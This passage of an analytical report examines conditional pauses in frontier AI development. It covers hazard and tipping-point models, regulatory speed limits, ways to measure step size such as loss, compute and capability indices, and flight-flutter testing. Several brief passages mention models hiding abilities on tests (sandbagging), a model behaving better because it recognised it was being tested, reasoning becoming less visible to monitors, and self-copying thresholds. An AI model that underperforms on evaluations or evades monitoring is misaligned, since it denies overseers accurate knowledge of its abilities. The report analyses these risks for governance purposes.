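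None of the three laws specifies a capability at which training must stop. A developer must stop training only if its own criteria require it, and only the European rules give an outside body much say over whether those criteria are good enough.

### Stopping now, stopping later and repairing afterwards

A conditional pause has two simpler alternatives. One is to stop at once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The other is to release a model, watch how people use it and fix problems as they appear, as companies do with most software.

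Releasing a model and repairing it later works well when the harm starts small and the company can remedy it. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct the model the next week. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a category of harm is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", so that repair would come too late. This condition is consistent with the economics of irreversible choices.

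*Aim for conditional pauses*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023, argued for tying a halt to evidence of danger instead of demanding one immediately. One attraction is that people who disagree about the risk can still accept the same rule. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a model will reach the trigger before the safeguards are ready, and another puts the chance at 5 per cent. Both would expect a one-year pause starting today to delay progress by a year. If the pause starts only if the trigger is reached before the safeguards are ready, the first person expects an average delay of 0.8 years and the second about 18 days, so the sceptic gives up little by agreeing. Karnofsky makes the same point without numbers, and adds that the commitment helps developers plan, because they know which safeguards they will need and roughly when.

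A later pause may also be more useful. Researchers would have a nearly dangerous model to study, and the developer would not have used up its lead over its rivals while its models could do little harm. But an immediate pause has the large advantage of not depending on a test, so it would still protect people from a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for.

Critics of conditional pauses also make an argument called retroactive if-then commitments. A list written in 2020 of the abilities that should halt AI development might well have included finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them without help, which is close to what OpenAI concluded about Astra. Models now have many of the abilities that people would have listed then, and the industry has not halted. These critics argue that developers should act as though they had made those earlier commitments and stop now, because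 otherwise they will explain away the next triggers too.

The argument is weaker where a developer passed a threshold with the required safeguards in place. Karnofsky's rule allows a model that can advise on weapons as long as nobody can extract that advice or steal the model, so the fact that a developer did not pause does not by itself show that the rule failed. Some early triggers also indicated danger poorly, and keeping them would have meant pausing for little benefit.

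Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for the stricter standard. The company that would have had to meet that standard therefore also decided to relax the trigger, though its reasoning may be correct, and a good rule should change as people learn more.

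The reason a developer gives for changing a commitment helps show whether it has learned something or simply finds the commitment inconvenient. Anthropic explained its change on self-copying by saying that the danger was smaller than it had thought. When it dropped its promise not to train without adequate safeguards, it said instead that rivals might continue training without them.

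## When smaller steps lower the risk and when they do not

Scaling frontier AI in small steps does not by itself lower the risk, though people propose staged scaling because many small steps look safer than one large leap.

Suppose capability runs from 0, for today's best model, to 1, for the strongest model anyone is considering. A danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere on this scale, and a developer that crosses it causes a catastrophe at once. If the developer jumps straight to 0.5, it has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the danger point.

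Now let the developer take fifty steps of 0.01 instead. The first step carries a risk of 1 per cent. Each safe step rules out a little more of the scale, so the chance of surviving the next one is the length that remains after it divided by the length that remained before it. The chance of surviving all fifty is

0.99/1 × 0.98/0.99 × 0.97/0.98 × … × 0.50/0.51 = 0.50.

Everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator, so the risk is again 50 per cent. The fiftieth step alone has a risk of nearly 2 per cent, about twice that of the first, because the danger point must by then lie in a range about half as long.

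Even if there may be no danger point at all, the next step can be riskier after a series of safe ones. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger point exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A first step of 0.1 then carries a risk of 5 per cent. Once the developer has reached 0.5 safely, the chance that a danger point exists has fallen to one in three, but the risk of the next 0.1 step has risen to 6.7 per cent. If danger points were much more likely at low levels, a safe record would lower the risk of the next step too.

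### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use. The model may act against its developer's intentions, and every further month gives it more chances to do so. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises, however slowly that happens. Together they give

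cumulative hazard = (state hazard per month × months) + (step hazard per unit of capability × units gained).

Slowing down stretches the same gain in capability over more months, so it increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose a climb takes 20 months at full speed, with a state hazard of 0.005 a month and a total step hazard of 0.3:

| Plan | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
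| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed, 20 months | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Full speed with a six-month pause | 0.13 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Half speed, 40 months | 0.20 | 0.30 | 39% |

A developer could avoid the extra hazard of a pause by also taking its current model out of use, but pauses do not usually include this step. Under one proposal that Gan examines, the developer would use all its computing power to serve customers during the pause.

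The hidden danger point is a pure step hazard. Going slowly neither raises nor lowers the risk, so the developer can control it only by choosing how far to go.

### Where to stop

Economists have studied that choice for groundwater, pollution and the climate. In a simple version, each unit of capability is worth 15 and a catastrophe costs 10. At level Q, the chance of meeting the danger point is 1/(1 − Q) per unit of further progress, so going on is worthwhile only while

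15 > 10/(1 − Q),

which means until Q reaches one third. A developer at 0.2 should go on to one third and stop. A developer that has already reached 0.5 should stay there. Further progress is not worth the risk, and going back would give up benefits without making anything safer, because the developer has already shown that everything up to 0.5 is safe.

Tsur and Zemel, in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, found this pattern for an aquifer that suffers irreversible damage if the water falls below some threshold. If the owner knows the threshold, the best policy leads to the same water level from any starting point. If the owner does not know it, the best policy is to hold the water level steady anywhere within an interval of levels, even where pumping more would be profitable under certainty. *Accounting for global warming risks*, also by Tsur and Zemel,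 reports an interval of this kind for atmospheric pollution.

A temporary pause has no value in these models because a developer learns nothing while paused. A developer below the interval should continue, and one inside it should stop permanently.

In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) model a policymaker who learns where a climate threshold lies by watching how the climate responds in each period. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping lowered optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C and raised the optimal carbon tax more strongly over time.

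*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds random fluctuations. The owner of a resource learns about the tipping point only when reserves fall to a new low, and bad luck can cause a new low even if the owner extracts nothing. An AI developer is in a similar position when users find ways to get more out of an existing model.

Depending on the numbers, the owner should either let reserves build up and extract only the surplus, or take a large amount first and then do the same. In a third case, there is no best policy. The owner would like to take a large amount at once, but only if that did not cross the tipping point, so the closest to a best policy is to extract continuously and extremely fast until the system tips. Small steps help in this case because the owner sees the tipping at once, survives it and can avoid overshooting,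 but the owner has no reason to take them slowly.

### A warning before the danger

Smaller steps are more useful if a visible warning sign appears before the danger point. Flight tests and drug trials depend on such signs. For AI, the sign might be a model that can carry out most of an attack but still fails at one stage.

Let the sign appear a distance m before the danger point, and let the developer look for it only between steps of size d. The developer gets a warning only if one of its stops falls within the last stretch of length m. Since the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, the chance of crossing it unwarned is

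1 − m/d if d is larger than m, and zero otherwise.

With d = 0.2 and m = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.25, or 75 per cent. For example, if the danger point is at 0.47, the sign appears at 0.42. The developer sees nothing at 0.4, and its next step takes it to 0.6, past the danger point. If the danger point is at 0.43, the sign appears at 0.38, so the developer sees it at 0.4 and stops.

A developer aiming for 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of having the danger point in its path. If it stops whenever it sees the sign, its risk depends heavily on the size of its steps:

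| Step size | Chance of missing the warning | Chance of catastrophe on the way to 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 75% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.06 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |

If the tests are perfect, steps shorter than 0.05 do not lower the risk further. If each test has a 20 per cent chance of missing the sign, steps of 0.05 give the developer only one test in which to catch it, while steps of 0.025 give two tests and reduce the chance of missing it to 4 per cent. The 4 per cent figure assumes that the two errors are independent, but a model that hid its ability in the first test would probably hide it in the second.

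The right step size therefore depends on m, which nobody can measure for a danger that nobody has encountered. If a dangerous ability emerges in one jump, m is zero and no step is small enough.

### Harm that arrives late

A developer may also be able to act after crossing the danger point if the harm takes time to arrive. Suppose the harm comes four months after the crossing, a test would reveal the crossing, and withdrawing the model takes one month. The developer then has three months to notice. If it tests every six months and is equally likely to cross at any time between tests, it will notice too late half the time. This is the missed-warning formula with months in place of distance, 1 − 3/6. Testing every three months would reduce the chance of noticing too late to zero.

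Often nobody can tell that a threshold has been crossed until the harm arrives. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) analyse this case, in which a catastrophe follows the crossing after a random delay. They compare it to skating on thin ice, where a skater who turns back after the first crack will be nearer the shore when the ice breaks and will come to less harm. The planner in their model, however, cannot observe the crossing and has to decide whether to turn back only on the suspicion that it has happened.

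They call this suspicion the "legacy of the past", meaning the chance that earlier advances have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. If a developer leaps to 0.5 on the scale used above, its legacy is 50 per cent. If the delay averages ten months and nothing happens, the legacy after t months is

e^(−t/10) / (1 + e^(−t/10)),

which is 27 per cent after ten months and 12 per cent after twenty. Standing still now teaches the developer something, and a fast recent climb leaves more to worry about than the same climb made years ago. A fast climb also goes further past the danger point before anyone finds out. At 0.05 a month, a developer would be 0.5 beyond it after an average delay, compared with 0.1 at a fifth of that speed.

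What the planner should do about a large legacy depends on whether retreat would reduce the damage. Let g be the gain from a little more progress, D the damage from a catastrophe, D′ the extra damage for each further unit of progress, h the chance of meeting the danger point per unit of progress, and π the legacy. Catastrophes that are under way arrive at rate a, and the discount rate is r. When it is best to climb steadily and then stop, the stopping point satisfies

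g = a/(a + r) × [(1 − π)hD + πD′].

If no catastrophe is under way, further progress risks starting one, with an expected loss of hD. If one is already under way, further progress only makes it worse, by D′.

The first theorem of Liski and Salanié covers cases in which retreat would do little good. The planner climbs steadily and then stops, and the larger the legacy at that point, the higher the stopping point. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because a planner who expects to lose everything soon has reason to enjoy the benefits first. In their pandemic example, a planner who puts production ahead of preventing deaths lets infections rise to 50 on the model's scale if sure that no collapse of the health system is coming, and to 110 if sure that one is.

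The second theorem covers cases in which damage rises steeply with the level reached. If the legacy is large enough, the planner carries out a real conditional pause by retreating, waiting while the suspicion fades, and then climbing again. A planner who had already passed the level at which new experiments stop being worthwhile returns to the old maximum and goes no further.

For AI, the second theorem fits harms that grow with a model's capability or number of users. The first fits a catastrophe that would be equally bad at any level, and taken literally, it implies that a very pessimistic developer should go faster. This conclusion assumes that a catastrophe, once triggered, always arrives. If switching off a model could cancel the harm, a developer with a large legacy would have a strong reason to switch it off.

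### Protection that grows between steps

Time between steps also helps if people use it to make the next step safer. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

In the earlier example, the whole climb had a cumulative hazard of 0.40, and a six-month pause added 0.03. If research during a pause before the climb halves the later hazard, the total is 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 33 to 21 per cent. If the research removes only 5 per cent of the later hazard, the total rises slightly, to 0.41. The pause lowers the total only if the research removes more than 7.5 per cent of the later hazard.

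Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, and builds a calibrated model around that unknown. The knowledge must also carry over to stronger models. If a method for detecting deception works on today's model but fails on the next one, it gives no protection during the step the developer paused for.

### Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit

Each of these reasons for taking steps suggests a different schedule. A developer needs short steps to catch warnings, long waits to find out about delayed harm, and productive research during those waits to build protection. A regulator setting the schedule would face a further problem, because the developer knows more than the regulator and bears less of the harm.

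Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse that problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or dangerous, and nobody knows which. In each period, the company chooses a level, which can represent how far it has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it. The level can rise but never fall. A higher level increases society's benefit in each period if the technology is beneficial, and society's loss if it is dangerous.

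The company can learn by doing, which risks permanently scaling up a dangerous technology, and by waiting, which delays the benefits of a good one. The two can also interact. A side effect may become visible only once the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed, and new evidence can change what earlier results seemed to show. Much of the earlier mathematics for such problems assumes that the two sources of information are independent, but Koh and Sanguanmoo do not assume this.

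The company sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. It also weighs gains more heavily than society does, or losses more lightly. The company in the earlier example that could lose at most 5 of a total loss of 60 would fit this description.

The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or bans. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of the technology at each date. The company moves freely and pays nothing below the cap, but it cannot exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap never falls, but how it rises depends on what the regulator learns. For example, it might be 1 this year, 2 next year and 3 the year after if the news is good, but stay at 2 if the news at level 2 is bad.

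The first theorem is that no policy guarantees society a better result than the cap, whatever the company knows privately and however lightly it takes the risks. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than follow its own best path, so no policy can guarantee more than the value of that path. The cap guarantees at least that much, because a company that stops below it has private evidence that makes caution worthwhile, and society, which is even more cautious, would want to stop on the same evidence.

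A tax gives no such guarantee, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show in *Robust Technology Regulation*, a companion paper that considers only learning by doing. A policy without a hard limit does worst under what they call "weak optimism", where each step without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, but not enough to justify the next step from society's point of view. With a possible gain of 10, a company that bears only 5 of the loss will go ahead whenever the chance of danger is below 67 per cent, while society would require it to be below about 14 per cent. If a run of safe steps lowers that chance from 60 per cent to 30, the company will want to continue the whole time even though society would want it to stop, and a hard limit would stop it anyway.

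The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A policy is time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. Many policies fail this test. For example, a company might stop early on purpose to get easier terms, or a regulator that had promised payments for reaching the cap might later prefer to cancel them so that the company would stop sooner on bad news. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee whatever the company's information and preferences. This result assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. It does not cover a new government with different aims or a company that rewrites its own policy.

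Both results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, provided making it safe gets no easier at higher levels. The speed limit can therefore reflect protection that grows between steps.

### What the speed limit does not settle

The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's starting belief about the danger, which the model assumes the company shares. The companion paper cites a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. Regulators who held those two estimates could set very different caps, and each cap would give the best guarantee under that regulator's own belief.

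The model also fixes what the regulator will learn at each level and date, whereas a real company has some control over what the regulator learns. Anthropic, for example, could redact the evidence on which METR based its assessment.

The model includes only one company, so no rival can overtake it while it waits at the cap. It treats danger as a loss in each period, with larger losses at higher levels, and includes no single event that ends everything. The model also assumes that someone can monitor the level and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to do that, where to set the limits and who should decide.

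They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. The argument from learning by doing carries some weight. The lack of significant harm so far supports only weak optimism, because a long run without a disaster would look much the same if scaling were approaching a danger point.

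The speed limit caps the level a company may have reached by each date, but it does not restrict the size of a step. A company that stayed at level 1 while the cap rose to 3 could go straight to 3. In the model this is fairly safe, because evidence arrives at every level on the way up and the company can stop at any of them. A developer that tests only after a training run cannot stop partway in response to evidence, and could jump over both the warning and the danger. The theorems support this limit, but they do not justify any particular step size.

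## How to measure the size of a step

A rule that limits the size of a step needs a unit. In the formula for a missed warning, 1 − m/d, the step d and the warning distance m are on the same scale of capability, which nobody can measure directly, so developers have to use a stand-in measure. If the stand-in rises by a tenth while a dangerous ability doubles, the developer has taken a much larger step than it intended.

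In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his call left open how to measure the pace. The main candidates are training compute, pretraining loss, general capability indices, and the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable.

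### Training compute

A developer can work out the compute of a training run in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40 per cent of that speed, perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

Raw compute leaves out improvements in method, and effective compute is hard to measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer that tested the design only in small runs would greatly underestimate the size of its next step.

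Developers can also get a stronger model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists letting a model work longer on each answer, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. A developer can also build a large model from a smaller one it has already trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) assumes that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, and suggests halving the legal threshold for models made this way. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation during use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules count only training compute and put no obligations on compute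 used to run a model.

Kaplan has said that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov cautions that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions. But some of the models below 10²⁶ did advance the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even with no limit on the pace of its own research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

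A law that uses the same figure to decide which models it covers would therefore miss some of the most capable ones. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

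Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a while. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a year. International agreements that monitor only large computing clusters have the same problem. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, because setting that threshold too low only causes some unnecessary testing.

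### Pretraining loss and the common limits

To measure pretraining loss, the developer takes text that the model did not see in training, splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N,

and perplexity is e^L, so the two carry the same information.

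On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses and argued for using them to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76.

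Pachocki's common limits would tie each further fall in loss to progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is an attractive measure partly because it covers a broad range of abilities in a single number and does not max out as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a large drop can warn of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave some earlier support to this last idea by proposing to study the appearance of new abilities in terms of loss instead of model size or compute.

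The warning is vague, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but a developer cannot tell from those figures whether they will be in mathematics or weapons design.

The time between limits could also be short. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss has declined by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months. At the 2022 to 2025 rate of about 0.022 a year, it would have taken seventeen months.

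Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, and Anthropic's figures are on a different scale, so Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 do not mean that Fable is three times better at predicting text. Even on identical text, the loss depends on how a developer splits the text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 30. The loss is 1.2 if the passage has 25 tokens and 1.5 if it has 20, although the model predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on the text.

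Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises both problems but still thinks the numbers are worth publishing, because the trend within one company is informative. He also notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later training. A rule based on loss would have recorded almost no steps during one of the field's fastest periods of improvement.

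### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds, as with GPT-4o and o3. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests, and the losses are comparable only within each company:

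| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Small differences in loss can also correspond to quite different gains in score. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November, loss fell by 0.012 and the score rose by 6.9 points. Per unit of loss reduction, the score rose about four times as much in the first case.

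Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse, and so appear to be still within the limit, while giving up almost nothing. The developer could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave a mismatch between the format of its training data and the test text. After reinforcement learning, the model could be just as good. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose no sales, and it might distort the measure without anyone intending to cheat.

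The third drawback is that developers could work around a cap on pretraining. They could apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller model, or even slip ordinary text prediction into the later stage. Kaplan argues that this could be more dangerous, because a flaw in how one task awards points can teach a model to chase scores, and heavy training strengthens the habit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks.

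As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of automated alignment tests on four Claude models that went through later training together. The misalignment score (lower is better) falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The tests cover only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary.

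Leaving pretraining uncapped also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve as well, and he judges it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped. His argument is strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which he describes as resting on "loss and other measurements".

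Lorica points to another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use the time at a limit to find better ways to train. When the limit lifted, they might then take a larger step than they would have without a pause.

### Capability indices

The obvious alternative is to measure the finished model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Their formula for the score of a model m on a test b is

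score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the test's difficulty, α_b how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so two models can have comparable scores even if they never took the same test.

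The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A staged rule could, for example, set each step at half that gap, counting improvements from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

An average score can hide changes in the ability that matters most. For example, a model could become much better at cyberattacks while its overall score rose only slightly. Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes a model, but acknowledge that this is not strictly true. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that used images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. The formula also overestimates how hard new tests are, because few models do well on them at first.

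Testers also can't calculate an index score until the developer has trained the model, and by then somebody could steal it. The index is not yet a common unit, either. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-ups, which may exaggerate Claude's lead.

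Kaplan thinks companies would find it harder to fake a low capability score than a high loss, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. That holds fairly well for a model on the market. But a company can test an internal model with little elicitation, which lowers its score without making it less useful. The model might also hold back on the test without being told to. A limit based on a capability index therefore requires outside testers with full access to the model.

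### The share of compute spent on capability research

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments and generating training data. A single run may need little compute even though developers used a great deal to work out how to do it. One possible measure is therefore how a company divides its total compute. Anthropic proposed this in September 2026 as one of three public measures of the pace of development.

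*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to do this in enough detail that outsiders could verify a slowdown. A company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, who or what started it, and the code or data involved. It would measure the capacity of different chips in a common unit and estimate how much stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide which jobs served capability research. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research, since otherwise a company could relabel much of its ordinary work as safety.

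The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 other projects chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. An outside auditor would check the figures. In an illustrative case, capability research takes 66 per cent of compute without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand determined cheating. A company might do research on computers outside the log or classify capability work as something else, even without deliberately lying. Conversations with customers can also become training data, so the company would have to report that part of its customer service separately. Dean and Larsen estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a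 company that reported using 20 per cent for capability research might be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it reported.

A share also differs from the other three units because it limits how fast a developer can move but does not measure how far it has gone, so it cannot show when a step is complete. If a company cut its share from 66 to 20 per cent while its total compute grew 3.3 times, it would still do as much capability research as before. Better methods could speed up that research further. A limit on the absolute number of chip-hours would address the growth in compute, but not the better methods.

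### Using several measures together

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for the finished model. The proposal also includes tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much humans remain involved. Evaluators working inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept, would test models before release. A developer would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research. Dean and Larsen's logs, which record the jobs a model runs or starts, could help verify that wait.

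A rule that uses several measures has to specify what happens when they disagree. Stopping when any one of them reaches its limit closes the gap that o3 would have passed through, but it produces more false alarms. If each of four measures had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm at a given step, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34 per cent. Waiting for all four to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but a developer could then keep going by holding down whichever measure was easiest to manipulate. A middle course is to let any one measure trigger closer testing and halt only if those tests cannot rule out the danger.

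## Flight tests, drug trials and reactor start-up

Test pilots fly a new aircraft at increasing speeds, operators bring a new reactor up to full power, and doctors give volunteers increasing doses of a new drug, all without knowing exactly where the danger begins. They proceed in steps, measuring and deciding what to do next after each one, so these fields offer decades of evidence on when staging works. Warnings of danger are most reliable in reactor start-up and least reliable in drug trials.

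### Raising an aircraft's speed

Flutter is a vibration that takes its energy from the airflow. Air pushes on a wing and makes it bend and twist, which changes how the air pushes. At low speeds, the vibration from a knock to the wing dies away. Above a critical speed, the air adds energy faster than the structure can absorb it, and the vibration grows, often until something breaks.

Early test pilots flew an aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it held together. According to *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), Von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test in Germany in 1935. He shook the aircraft at its natural frequencies at progressively higher speeds and plotted the size of the response, which would rise steeply as flutter approached. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because the equipment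 shook the structure too weakly and recorded the response poorly.

Modern teams hold the aircraft at a steady speed, shake it and estimate the damping, which measures how quickly the vibration dies away. They extrapolate the trend to the next speed. If damping is 0.10 at 300 knots, 0.08 at 320 and 0.06 at 340, a straight line through these values reaches zero at 400 knots, so 360 looks safe. The work is slow. The F-14 fighter needed 489 shaking runs to clear its basic range of speeds and altitudes.

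Extrapolation works well when damping falls gradually. On a modified KC-135 tanker, two vibrations at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second began to couple as speed rose, and the damping fell steadily until the team judged it unsafe to go on. On an F-16 carrying bombs and fuel tanks, straight-line extrapolation closely predicted the onset of instability. The team could check the prediction because the vibration stayed small enough to fly through. The early paper *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* reports one case in which extrapolation predicted flutter and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible.

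A simplified textbook model shows why damping can collapse between test points. Suppose that a wing can bend at one frequency and twist at another, and that the air couples the two motions more strongly as speed rises. Ignoring damping, the two frequencies f satisfy

f² = ½(a + b) ± ½√[(a − b)² − 4c²q²].

Here a and b are the squares of the frequencies in still air, c is the coupling strength, and q is the pressure of the airflow, which rises with the square of speed. While the quantity under the root is positive, the wing has two separate frequencies and neither vibration grows. When it turns negative, the frequencies merge and one vibration starts to grow.

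If the wing's two frequencies are 3 and 4 cycles a second in still air, they are still about 3.3 and 3.7 at 95 per cent of its critical speed, and its damping has not changed. An engineer who watched only the damping would see no trend until flutter began. The frequencies converge at an increasing rate, with about two-fifths of the convergence in the last 5 per cent of speed. Real wings have some damping and often show signs of flutter earlier, but Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. If the warning appears five knots before flutter and the test points are twenty knots apart, the missed-warning formula gives a 75 per cent chance of missing it. Kehoe considers the acceleration between test points the most critical part of the test, because engineers then have only raw sensor traces to judge by.

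A flight test can also miss the danger if it shakes the aircraft too weakly. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 passed flutter tests in which the team shook the structure using only control movements and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, rudder movements produced no flutter at one speed, but small rockets set it off at a speed five knots lower. Similarly, weak elicitation can fail to reveal a dangerous ability in an AI model.

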